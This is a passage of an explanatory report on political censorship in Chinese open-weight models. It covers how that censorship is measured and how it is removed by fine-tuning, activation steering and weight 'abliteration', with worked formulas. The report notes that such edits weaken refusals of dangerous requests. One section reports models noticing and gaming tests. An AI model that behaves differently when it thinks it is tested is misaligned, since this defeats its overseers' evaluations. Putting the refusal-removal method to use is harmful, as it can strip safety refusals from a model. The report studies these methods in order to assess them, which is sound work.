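| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
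| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The newest model put the official line into a third of its replies, nearly seven times as often as the oldest, even though a refusal test would rate it as about twice as open. Its typical reply was also about four times as long. Across all the models, the most common technique was to replace the sensitive subject with a harmless one. One reply described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade", and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

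Yang and colleagues treat the trend as descriptive because four models are too few for a firm statistical test. Even an unbroken rise across four models would give a p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The models also differ in size, and the last has a new architecture. Better image recognition might also explain part of the rise, since a model can't reframe a famous protest photograph it doesn't recognise. When the prompt named the subject without including a picture, the nine models together reframed 36.5% of the time and refused 25.0% of the time.

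The trend agrees with what Vals AI found for text in October, but it doesn't hold for every developer. In Aleph Alpha's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the sensitive questions, more than the 36% that Pan and Xu measured for an early 2025 DeepSeek model, though the two tests used different questions. Qwen still doesn't answer every question frankly either. CBS News reported in October that it had "no memory of Tiananmen Square".

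Refusals also depend on what the user wants. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the setting. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people, even for a peaceful pro-government rally, than help with expressing an opinion. A test of only factual questions would miss many of these refusals. In Chinese, the models more often deflected requests instead of openly declining them, so a simple count of refusals would miss those replies too.

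### How far can one trust the scores?

The easiest way to grade thousands of replies is to search them for stock phrases such as "I am unable to assist". When Yang and colleagues tried this on their own data, the search found 73% of the outright refusals but only 4.6% of the reframed replies. A combination of three such checks, on wording and length, still missed 83.5% of the reframed replies. A reframed reply, such as one that calls a detention camp a training centre, contains no telltale phrase and is often long.

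Judge models do much better, though they also miss a lot. Three human experts labelled 200 of the replies, and their majority view was the standard for testing the judges. When Claude marked a reply as reframed, the experts agreed 86% of the time, but Claude caught only 44% of the replies that the experts had marked. For every 100 replies that the experts marked as reframed, Claude would flag 44 of them and about 7 others. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged fewer replies and missed about as many. If the same error rates hold for each Qwen model, the reframing percentages in the table are roughly half of what the experts would have found.

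Such errors seem to cancel out only partly in comparisons, although Yang and colleagues argue that they largely do because the judge misses slant in every model. The Chinese models reframed 3.2 times as often as the other two with Claude as judge, but only 1.6 times as often with GPT-5.5 as judge or going by the human majority. In those last two cases, the difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. A provider that compares a model before and after a fix should therefore use at least two judges and have people check a sample.

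The experts often disagreed with each other too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.97 on whether a reply was a refusal but 0.39 on whether it was reframed. Some answers are hard to judge. In Aleph Alpha's test, for example, Qwen 3.6 was asked about censorship in the United States. It began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's internet controls as good for social stability. Readers might disagree about whether that answer should pass.

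Simpler questions are easier to grade. Lim and Röttger asked annotators only whether a text was for or against its subject, and agreement was about 0.77 in English and 0.76 in Chinese, on a similar but not identical measure. Their judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.81 out of 1 against the human labels. But a stance scale doesn't measure accuracy, so an accurate report on the camps in Xinjiang and an unfair attack on China could both be rated negative.

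Accuracy scores can also mislead, so an accuracy test is more useful for finding slant if it separates false statements from missing ones. Yang and colleagues checked whether each reply contained all the facts they expected, and 84.7% did not. Non-Chinese models failed more often than Chinese ones (92.0% against 84.0% for Chinese prompts). Most failures without reframing were omissions, which can happen simply because a model doesn't know who is in the picture. Among the failed replies, 57.0% of those with reframing made up or relabelled facts, compared with 12.9% of those without.

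#### Models that notice the test

Some models now recognise when they are being tested and may answer differently. When Vals AI forced models to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially. The models' written reasoning also showed much more awareness of the test, including speculation about which answer the tester expected. Vals AI had earlier found that the difference between simplified and traditional characters was much larger in multiple-choice questions than in open ones. Questions with fixed answers are easy to grade, but they are a poor substitute for the open questions that people actually ask.

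Chinese models are probably getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months they went from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American models. That research covered safety tests. On political questions, noticing a test could make a model's answers more or less slanted, depending on whether it takes the tester for a Chinese regulator or a foreign critic. Questions copied from real users' conversations, without labels or a fixed answer format, should make the test harder to spot.

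#### Whose standard?

Every score also depends on what the testers consider a good answer. Vals AI says it judges from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, and its definition counts support for government authority as pro-China, even though many people outside China hold that view. *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs* used Mistral's answers as the "unbiased" control, so any bias in those answers counts as neutral, and a model that corrects one of Mistral's mistakes looks biased.

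Chinese developers use tests with the opposite standard. CMMLU, one of the tests that China Media Project examined, has a "security study" section with questions about China's armaments and American military strategy. A model can do well on such a test by giving answers that Vals AI would count against it.

Yang and colleagues reduced this dependence by writing down the documented facts for each image beforehand. A reply that agreed with Beijing and stayed faithful to those facts didn't count as reframed. This works well for events such as Qin Gang's removal from office or Liu Xiaobo's Nobel Prize, where the documented facts supply most of a good answer, but less well for Taiwan's status, where people who accept the same facts still disagree. Providers can report the two kinds of question separately, so that a dispute over the standard for Taiwan doesn't cast doubt on the score for plain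 facts.

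## Does further training remove the slant?

Anyone who has the weights and a good set of answers can fine-tune a Chinese model to discuss subjects it used to refuse. Microsoft and the American AI search company Perplexity both did this to DeepSeek-R1 in the first half of 2025, and refusals almost disappeared in their own tests. It is less clear that the new answers were balanced, because both companies mostly measured whether the model answered at all. Both models are now out of date, and hosts have mostly stopped offering them.

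### How to retrain a finished model

The modifier first lists subjects on which the model refuses or gives the official line, then collects or writes questions about each one. A question about the removal of officials might be "Why was Qin Gang dismissed?" The set should also include indirect questions. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan, which a financial firm might want to know.

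Next, the modifier translates the questions, since a model can be fairly frank in English but slanted in Chinese. The modifier then produces a good answer to each question. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the examples need to include reasoning too. Examples with only answers could teach the model to stop reasoning about these subjects.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make each token of the example reply more probable given the question. Finally, whoever is modifying the model tests it on new questions and compares the answers with those from before training. The tests should also cover maths, coding and safety, which fine-tuning can damage.

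The training uses fairly little text. Forty thousand examples of a thousand words each come to 40 million words, compared with trillions in pretraining. But it requires machines with enough memory to hold the model. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times as much memory unless it updates only a small part of the weights.

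### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity released R1 1776 in February 2025. Human experts identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, and the company built a classifier to recognise questions about them in several languages. It kept questions from its own users that the classifier flagged with high confidence, as long as the users had agreed to let it train on them and the questions contained no personal information. This left about 40,000 questions.

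Perplexity said that one of its biggest challenges was finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to these questions. It didn't disclose where the answers and the reasoning came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

To test the result, Perplexity compiled more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Its model card, *R1 1776*, says that people and judge models looked for replies that were evasive or "overly sanitized". *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that they found no censored replies from R1 1776 or GPT-4o, while the original R1 censored about 85% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5%.

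General ability hardly changed in Perplexity's tests. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a drop of about a third of a problem. Scores on tests of general knowledge, reading and easier maths changed by a few tenths of a percentage point.

An outside test a few weeks later was less favourable. A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 politically sensitive requests, such as writing an essay about censorship under China's Great Firewall. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that R1 1776 refused many of the requests when they were in Chinese. Xlr8harder suspected a "generalization failure", in which behaviour a model learns in one language doesn't fully carry over to another.

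### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft's version followed in April 2025 and used far more data. The company wrote about 350,000 examples in several languages on subjects where people had reported bias. It added 110,000 examples from the public training set Tulu 3 that teach a model to decline harmful requests. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* compares the result with both the original R1 and R1 1776. The political test had 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, and the safety test had 320 requests for harmful or copyrighted material.

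| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled in the answer | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled in the reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| School maths in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
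| School maths in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

Both fine-tuned models answered almost every sensitive prompt, but MAI-DS-R1's answers were more relevant to the question. Microsoft uses the relevance score to catch replies that change the subject instead of refusing. The score doesn't measure accuracy or balance, so a relevant reply that gave the official line could still get full marks. Other ways of removing refusals can also leave bias in place. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that models edited to stop refusing kept their bias about Taiwan.

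The drop in Chinese maths is surprising, since Perplexity's training was about politics. The published tests Perplexity used are in English, so they wouldn't have shown it. Microsoft also measured lower coding scores for R1 1776 than for the original. Fine-tuning doesn't have to cause such damage, since MAI-DS-R1 did slightly better than the original in Chinese maths. But developers who test a modified model's general ability only in English can easily miss it.

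R1 1776 fulfilled about 13 more harmful requests out of 320 than the original R1, which may be chance. MAI-DS-R1 fulfilled fewer than half as many as the original, probably because of the 110,000 safety examples. The rate fell most on requests for copyrighted text, from 75% to 26%, and it also fell on chemical and biological threats, from 36% to 14%. A provider can evidently make a model more open about politics and more careful about weapons in the same round of training.

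Microsoft ran these tests itself, comparing its product with a competitor's, and its test prompts probably cover much the same subjects as its training data. Perplexity's evaluation has the same weakness. The scores are good evidence that fine-tuning works on the subjects in the training set, but they can't show what happens on subjects that neither company thought of.

### A search for refused topics

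In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find refusals without listing the subjects in advance. It uses prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. They start with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and prefill something like "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes (1)". The model then tends to continue the list.

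The program takes up to ten terms from each list and removes duplicates. To check a term, it has the model write six requests about it and then answer them without prefilling. If the model refuses at least half the time, the term counts as refused, and the program uses it to start another list. A language model later sorts the refused terms into broader topics.

The researchers first tested the crawler on a version of Tulu 3, because its developers had published the 36 topics they trained it to refuse. The crawler found 83% of them. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 77% and took fewer prompts. But in DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller relative of R1, only the crawler found the Chinese political topics.

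The researchers then tested Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at 16-bit and 8-bit precision. Hosts often quantise a model, which means rounding its parameters so that each takes up fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory needed and usually has little effect on answer quality. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan, human rights and COVID-19, while the 16-bit version refused none of them. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 16-bit version described the protests, but the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and apologised that it couldn't answer.

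Perplexity's own API behaved like the 8-bit model. An engineer at the company confirmed that it was running the quantised version, so customers were getting a more censored model than the unquantised one whose scores Perplexity had published. The company fixed this by 8 April 2025. Quantisation may also explain some of the refusals that xlr8harder saw in Chinese, if that test used the same API.

Rager and colleagues don't establish why rounding had this effect. Fine-tuning may have changed many parameters only slightly, and rounding may then have pushed some of them back towards their old values. The result comes from one model and one kind of quantisation, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning usually fails in this way.

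The 16-bit result is some of the better independent evidence that Perplexity's training worked, because the crawler wasn't limited to the company's list of topics. But the crawler detects only refusals, so a model that repeated the official line at length would also pass.

The lesson about precision also applies to newer models. FriendliAI's *ReAligned Qwen3.5 35B A3B NVFP4* is a compressed copy of a 2026 fine-tune, reduced from 70.2 gigabytes to 21.7. Its description refers readers to the original model's evaluation and limitations, which are listed as applying "unchanged". After what happened to Perplexity, a host should repeat the political test on the compressed copy.

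### Fine-tunes of 2026 models

The best-documented successor is ReAligned-Qwen3.5, which Eric Hartford of the American company LazarusAI released in 2026. Featherless' *ReAligned Qwen3.5 27B* describes a 27-billion-parameter version, and the family also includes models small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

Hartford gave Qwen3.5 a wide range of prompts on censored subjects, scored the replies with a small classifier, and dropped every prompt that already got an acceptable answer. Training only on the remaining prompts should do less damage to the model's other abilities, but the model card for Lazarus-Ai's *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B* gives no maths or coding scores to confirm this.

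Hartford first trained the model on example answers, as Perplexity and Microsoft did. In the second round, the model wrote several answers to each question, the classifier scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Answers also earned points for refusing harmful requests unrelated to politics and for clear writing. To reduce the computing needed, Hartford trained a small set of additional weights instead of changing all the existing ones.

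On LazarusAI's own benchmark, the share of biased answers fell from 84.2% to 4.1%, close to GPT-4o's 3.1%. But the classifier that scored answers during training may also have graded the benchmark, since the model card lists no other grader. A model trained against a classifier can learn to score well on it without becoming less slanted, which is why Hartford recommends human evaluation. The card also gives only one set of results for a family of models that ranges from 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters.

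FriendliAI describes another recent method, which starts from 866 topics chosen by experts on Chinese politics, society and foreign relations. Part of the training uses pairs of answers in which one is better according to written principles. The developers check for overshoot during training and don't assume the last saved version is the best. This seems sensible, because a model that stops defending Beijing could go on to reject accurate statements simply because Beijing also makes them.

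In July 2026, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing removed weights it considered responsible for the restrictions in GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, then put the models through a "healing" process to preserve their abilities. Its *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) reports that Qwen fell from 58.53 to 55.07 on a test of following instructions and from 82.01 to 79.47 on a coding test, with most other scores about the same or slightly better. GLM lost four points on a command-line test but gained nearly five in coding. The company measured censorship with an internal benchmark that mixes Chinese political questions with other sensitive requests, so its results are hard to compare with anyone else's.

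### Who writes the new answers?

Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate whatever answers the modifier supplies, even careless or one-sided ones. The modifier can hire people to write these answers, take them from another company's model, or get them from the model being modified.

Microsoft used DeepSeek-R1 itself to write both the reasoning and the answers. R1 often refused to answer, but it had much of the information. Rager and colleagues show that R1 will describe the Tiananmen protests in detail if its reasoning starts with the words "I know that." Microsoft doesn't explain how it got usable answers. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing is less likely to change its style or general reasoning, but some official framing may survive in the new answers unless someone checks them carefully.

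The modifier's own views are more likely to get in when the training answers come from people or a Western model. Perplexity named its model after the year of the American Declaration of Independence and promised "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". Its training answers are private, so outsiders can't check whether those on Taiwan, for example, reported Beijing's position fairly or left it out. Microsoft's 350,000 examples are private too.

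Hartford is more open about the choice of target. In his model card, he says he aims for "International Institutional Consensus", which includes academic work, international reporting and human rights documentation, and he warns that the model may lean too far towards Western institutions. The scoring method makes this a real possibility, because the program described in Hartford's *ReAligned Classifier* sorts answers into just two groups, "China-biased" and "Western-biased". In the model card, he calls the second group "internationally contextualized".

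The classifier has only two groups, so it has no separate category for a balanced answer. An answer that explains Beijing's claim to Taiwan and attributes it properly might score lower than one that never mentions the claim, and training would then favour the omission. Hartford also points out that a developer could use the same classifier with the reward reversed to make a model favour Chinese framing.

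A developer that retrains a model could reduce these problems by publishing a sample of the training answers, along with the instructions it gave to the people or models that wrote them. It could also have people with different political views review the answers on disputed questions such as Taiwan's status.

### When the base model changes

Fine-tuning changes the weights of only one model. When the original developer releases a better model, whoever did the fine-tuning has to repeat it on the new model or leave users with the old one.

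This happened to R1 within months, when DeepSeek released an updated version, R1-0528, in May 2025. R1-0528 was the most censored in CAISI's tests, and China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that it handled sensitive questions differently from earlier DeepSeek models. Users of R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 had to choose between keeping the fix and getting the update.

Microsoft stopped collecting data for MAI-DS-R1 in March 2025, before the model came out, and confirmed in a data summary that it wasn't collecting more (Microsoft, 2025). No provider has served the model on OpenRouter since 12 December 2025 (OpenRouter, *MAI DS R1*). Microsoft retired it from Azure on 27 February 2026 and suggested "Any DeepSeek model available in the Model catalog" as a replacement. Customers who had chosen MAI-DS-R1 to avoid DeepSeek's political answers would get those answers again if they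 followed this suggestion.

Something similar has happened to R1 1776. In July 2025, UiPath's *Release notes* still listed it among the Perplexity models that its automation software supported. By November 2026, OpenRouter's *R1 1776* showed prices for Perplexity's current models but not for R1 1776, so it is probably no longer available there. Anyone can still download the weights of both models, but running either one requires enough hardware for 671 billion parameters, and neither has information about events after about 2024.

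Keeping up with new releases has become harder. Forkast counted four major Chinese open-weight releases between 27 July and 25 August 2026, each from a different company and with a different internal design. The largest, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Hartford's model card lists Qwen3.6, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as work in progress, but Qwen3.8 has since replaced Qwen3.6, and Kimi K3 has replaced Kimi K2.6.

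The expense is also hard to justify when few people use the model. Hugging Face showed 38 downloads in a month for the 2-billion-parameter ReAligned model, far fewer than for Qwen's own models.

The modifier can reuse the topic list, the questions, most of the answers and the tests for each new model. But it should put all the questions to the new model first, because a model that reframes will fail on different questions from one that refuses. It also has to add recent events to the list, have someone write answers about them, and test the finished model in every language and at the precision its users will get. A host that offers a dozen Chinese models and updates them every few months would have to do this work continually.

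## Can the slant be removed inside the model without retraining?

Fine-tuning has to start again with each new model, so some researchers change the calculations inside a finished model instead. They look for a pattern in the model's activations that accompanies refusals, then subtract it, either while the model runs or permanently in the weights. In the best-documented case, a large Qwen model went from refusing 92% of political questions to refusing 24%, and it still refused dangerous requests. It's much less clear that the new answers are accurate.

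### Estimating a refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, the activations for each token form a list of numbers, usually thousands long, which can be thought of as a position in a space with that many dimensions. Questions that the model handles similarly tend to lie near each other in that space.

To estimate a refusal direction, researchers collect questions that the model refuses and others that it answers. They record the activations just before each reply begins and average them within each group. Subtracting the average for answered questions from the average for refused questions gives an arrow that points from answering towards refusing. Scaling this arrow to a length of 1 gives the refusal direction, written v.

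Steering means changing the activations along such a direction while the model runs. The simplest formula is

h′ = h − a × v

where h is the original activation, h′ is the new one, and a is the amount to subtract. The model then continues its calculation from h′.

Suppose a layer's activation had only two numbers. The activations average (3, 4) for refused questions and (−3, −4) for answered ones. The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so the refusal direction v is (0.6, 0.8). A new question about Tiananmen Square has the activation (7, 1). Its position along v is 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5, the same as for the average refused question, so the model will probably refuse.

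| Amount subtracted | New activation | Position along v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (7, 1) | 5 |
| 2.5 (half removed) | (5.5, −1) | 2.5 |
| 5 (fully removed) | (4, −3) | 0 |
| 10 | (1, −7) | −5 |

Removing the component along v entirely puts the question's activation halfway between refusing and answering, where the model could do either. Subtracting 10 instead moves it to the position of the average answered question. The part of the activation at right angles to v stays the same in both cases, so ideally it still encodes what the question was about. In a real model, some useful information also lies along v, so subtracting too much can damage the answer.

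### A dial for refusals

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, made this idea adjustable with a setting from −1 to 1. They first remove everything along the refusal direction, then add back an amount determined by the setting. In the two-number example, a setting of −1 moves every question to −5 along v, wherever it started. Subtracting a fixed 10 from every question would instead move a harmless one from −5 to −15, which is unnecessary and might make the answer worse.

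They also refined how they estimate the direction. Their program scores each prompt from −1 to 1 by how likely the model is to refuse it, based on stock phrases in the first words of its replies. Prompts that the model clearly refuses or clearly answers count more in the averages, and uncertain prompts serve as the zero point.

The researchers tested this "refusal-compliance" vector on eight small American and Chinese models. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a setting of −1 cut the average refusal probability from 91% to 6% on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. On harmless instructions, a setting of 1 raised it from 1% to 100%. At 0, the models tested refused about half the time, as one would expect if fully removing the vector leaves them undecided about whether to refuse.

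This shows that the direction controls refusal. But Cyberey and Evans estimated it from general harmful and harmless requests, and these tests included no specifically Chinese political questions. They tested those questions on reasoning models.

### Skipping the reasoning

DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models, including some based on Qwen. Cyberey and Evans gave three of these 1,455 prompts that the Chinese government would probably object to, as well as several hundred harmful and harmless prompts. On the political prompts, the models often left their reasoning section empty and went straight to the answer, which Cyberey and Evans call thought suppression.

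| Model size (parameters) | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Skipped reasoning without refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25% | 60% | 35% |
| 7 billion | 32% | 75% | 44% |
| 32 billion | 44% | 75% | 33% |

The models skipped their reasoning on at most about 5% of the harmful prompts and 3% of the harmless ones, so the behaviour is fairly specific to politics. They skipped it in almost every political refusal. A search for refusal phrases would miss the replies in the last column, many of which were close to the government's position. These replies tended to concern challenges to China's sovereignty, while outright refusals were more common for controversial historical events and criticism of leaders.

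Skipped reasoning, or thought suppression, is easier to detect than a refusal because the first token after the marker that opens the reasoning section shows whether the model is about to reason or stop. Cyberey and Evans scored each prompt using the probabilities of the two tokens that indicate these outcomes, then estimated a second direction from the scores. When they steered the 7-billion-parameter model away from thought suppression, it became more likely to start reasoning.

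In their examples, the steered model could explain why the Tiananmen protests are a taboo subject in China, so it already had the information. Its answer on Taiwan changed with the strength of the steering. Without steering, it skipped its reasoning and upheld the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. At a steering strength of −0.5, it acknowledged the matter was complex, and at −1.5 it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation.

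In the Taiwan example, the answer at −0.5 is probably the closest to balanced, and stronger steering replaced one government's position with a contested position on the other side. The Tiananmen example uses a setting of −1. A provider that picks a single strength for all questions will therefore overcorrect some answers and leave others slanted. It could also let users choose the strength. The main measurements cover whether the model starts to reason, so neither they nor these individual examples show how often steering leads to a good answer.

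### Steering an 80-billion-parameter Qwen

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) applied the method to a much larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, in *Refusal Steering*. All three work at Multiverse Computing, the Spanish company that later removed restrictions from GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6.

They found that matching stock phrases no longer worked for these models, because many replies were evasive without being open refusals. One such reply included the claim that "Public discourse in China remains vibrant". They therefore used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B as a judge model and had it count official-line answers, changes of subject and omissions as refusals too.

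The judge labels five replies to each prompt, with +1 for a refusal and −1 for an answer. The program averages the labels, giving more weight to the replies the model was more likely to write. If four equally likely replies are refusals and one is an answer, the score is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. The program counts a prompt as refused if its score is above zero.

#### Correcting for ordinary variation

The second change concerns the direction itself. Answered questions differ from each other in many ways that have nothing to do with refusing, such as subject and length. A simple difference between averages can pick up some of this variation, and subtracting it then disturbs ordinary answers. The corrected direction is proportional to

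(S + λI)⁻¹ × d

where d is the difference between the two averages and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the answered questions vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number (0.01 here) that keeps the calculation stable when there are few examples. Statisticians call this last part ridge regularisation.

In the two-number example, d is (6, 8). Suppose that, across the answered questions, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. If we ignore λ, the formula divides 6 by 9 and 8 by 1. After scaling to length 1, the direction changes from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.08, 1.00). Steering now barely changes the first number, which varies so much among answered questions that a difference there could easily come from something other than refusing.

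The best version combined this correction with weighting by refusal score. García-Ferrero and colleagues estimated it from about 5,200 prompts, including maths, coding and everyday conversation prompts as examples of what the model should still answer normally. They applied it weakly at 16 layers. The table compares it with a simple difference between averages, estimated from a narrower set of roughly 1,100 prompts about China and applied more strongly at four layers.

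| Test | Original | Simple difference | Weighted ridge version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions refused | 92.4% | 33.2% | 23.8% |
| Harmful requests refused (JailbreakBench) | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| School maths | 96.7% | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| Coding | 95.7% | 94.5% | 93.9% |
| Following instructions | 88.5% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Engineering questions | 76.9% | 72.6% | 67.7% |
| Health questions | 75.1% | 74.8% | 75.3% |
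| Philosophy questions | 73.0% | 69.3% | 69.5% |

Neither improvement was enough by itself. The model still refused 47% of political questions with the weighted ridge version on the narrow set of prompts, and 59% with the simple difference on the broad set.

The political result is large, and it includes some reframing because of how the judge defined a refusal. But the drop of nine percentage points in engineering is serious for a company that wants the model for technical work. The researchers tested only three MMLU-Pro subjects, so there may be similar losses elsewhere. The method might also do less well on other kinds of political questions, because the political test came from the same collection as many of the prompts used to estimate the direction, and much of that collection consists of machine-written variations on a set of starting questions.

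García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 30–40%, rather than zero, a reasonable target because some of the 340 test questions could be read as incitement to insurrection or involve serious legal risks. The best version refused less often than that, so it may have answered a few questions they thought a model could reasonably refuse.

Reversing the sign of the same steering vector raised the refusal rate from 25% to nearly 50% on questions about world politics, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. The change had little effect on general prompts. Trying to raise the rate to 100% made the model refuse most ordinary prompts as well. A host could therefore use steering to impose its own restrictions, and its customers might not be able to tell.

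### Permanent edits to the weights

Steering requires the host to add a step to the software that runs the model, but the host can then adjust the steering's strength, turn it off, or apply it only to some questions.

Developers can instead edit the weights so that the model's layers can no longer write along the refusal direction, a method hobbyists call "abliteration". This typically removes the direction completely on every question, and anyone can run the edited file in standard software. But if the edit goes too far, users can't reduce its strength and can only go back to the original model.

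The developer Leonard Lin's 2024 project, deccp, was one of the first attempts to use this against Chinese censorship. *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship* explains how Lin collected prompts that Qwen2-7B-Instruct refused, checked them by hand, and removed a single direction from the model's weights, which seemed to work. Both steering papers later used his prompts.

Lin proposed going beyond the edit in future work by comparing the model's replies with good reference answers to find misinformation, and then training the model further to correct "some of the problematic answers". Lin had already found, according to Willison's (2024) summary, that Qwen2 refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English on the same questions, but that some replies lectured the user or contained "indignant nationalist propaganda". Removing refusals would do little for Chinese-speaking users who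 get such replies, so further training might be necessary.

#### Interpretic AI's edit of Qwen3.8-27B

Interpretic AI's October 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B-Uncensored-v2, is a more recent example. The company tested it in Chinese with Pan and Xu's 145 questions, and another language model judged whether each answer was censored. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that on the 113 politically sensitive questions, censored answers fell from 98 (86.7%) to 4 (3.5%).

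Testing in Chinese was sensible. The anoni.net community's *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), the Chinese edition of the same article, cites a May 2025 review by the research project SpeechMap, which found that modified Chinese models improved clearly in English but only slightly in Chinese. An edit that works in Chinese has probably passed the harder test, but Interpretic AI didn't test political questions in any other language.

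The company's figures are hard to check. Its model page describes the method only as a "targeted weight edit" and comes with no paper or code. The page doesn't name the judge model or say whether people checked any of its grades. By contrast, Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), about a fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model, links to the weights, the training data and the test questions. Outsiders can still download Alibaba's original model and Interpretic AI's edited one, and repeat the comparison with Pan and Xu's questions and their own judge.

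In the company's own tests, as reported by the anoni.net community, the model refused 95 of 100 harmful requests after the edit, compared with all 100 before, and its scores on general tests fell slightly. Because the sample was small, five failures in 100 are consistent with a true failure rate of about 2% to 11%, which is a wide range for a provider with millions of users.

### Why dangerous requests can get through

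Post-training probably teaches both political and safety refusals through examples with similar stock replies, so the model may represent "decline this" similarly whether the question is about Tiananmen or a weapon. An edit that removes this shared signal would weaken both kinds of refusal. Cyberey and Evans note that a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that separates refusing harmful requests in general from answering them.

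Even when the two kinds of refusal are distinct, their directions can overlap. Suppose the model in the two-number example refuses political questions along (0.6, 0.8) and weapons questions along (1, 0). Subtracting 10 along the political direction also moves a weapons question 6 points towards an answer. If the directions were at right angles, the subtraction wouldn't move the weapons question along (1, 0).

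Model size seems to matter. García-Ferrero and colleagues also applied their best method to two Qwen models with 4 billion parameters. Political refusals fell by about as much as intended, but the models also refused fewer harmful requests.

| Model | Political questions refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
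| 4B, without reasoning | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

Steering caused the smallest loss in the large model and the greatest in the small one that doesn't reason. García-Ferrero and colleagues think that small models represent all kinds of refusal similarly, while the large one represents them more distinctly. This is plausible, but the large model also has a different architecture, and three models aren't enough to separate the explanations. If this pattern holds, it would be a problem for people who run small Qwen models on a laptop, because they have the most to gain from a ready-made edit and usually have no service filter to catch what the model lets through.

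The choice of examples also affects how many harmful requests get through. In the 80-billion-parameter model, the simple method let through 19 of 100 when it used the narrow set of China prompts, compared with one for the best version. Another option is conditional steering, which García-Ferrero and colleagues mention but didn't test. It changes the activations only when they match a chosen pattern, such as that of a question about Chinese politics. The model should then still refuse most weapons requests, though it might answer a dangerous request that is also political.

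Before release, a provider should run the same safety test on the original and the changed model, with far more than 100 requests and in every language it supports. A political test can't detect damage to safety, and tests of general ability can miss it too. The 4-billion-parameter model that lost almost half its refusals of harmful requests scored within about one percentage point of the original on all six ability tests.

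### An answer can still be false

A refusal direction can only help if the problem is that the model refuses. Qwen wrongly told Ablove and colleagues that Qin Gang hadn't been dismissed. Because it answered rather than refused, steering it away from refusal has nothing obvious to correct.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models frequently state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The form of the slant can also vary by subject within one model. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights* found that Qwen3.5-9B refused to answer questions about Tiananmen, answered questions about Taiwan and Xinjiang with propaganda, and deflected questions about Xi Jinping.

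That study worked with separate directions for refusing and for the official line. If the two really are separate, removing one can leave the other in place, so anyone modifying the model would have to find and adjust both. Adjusting the direction for the official line also has risks. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* reports that in a small share of the 1,056 steered replies, pushing too hard on Tiananmen made the model deny events or become incoherent.

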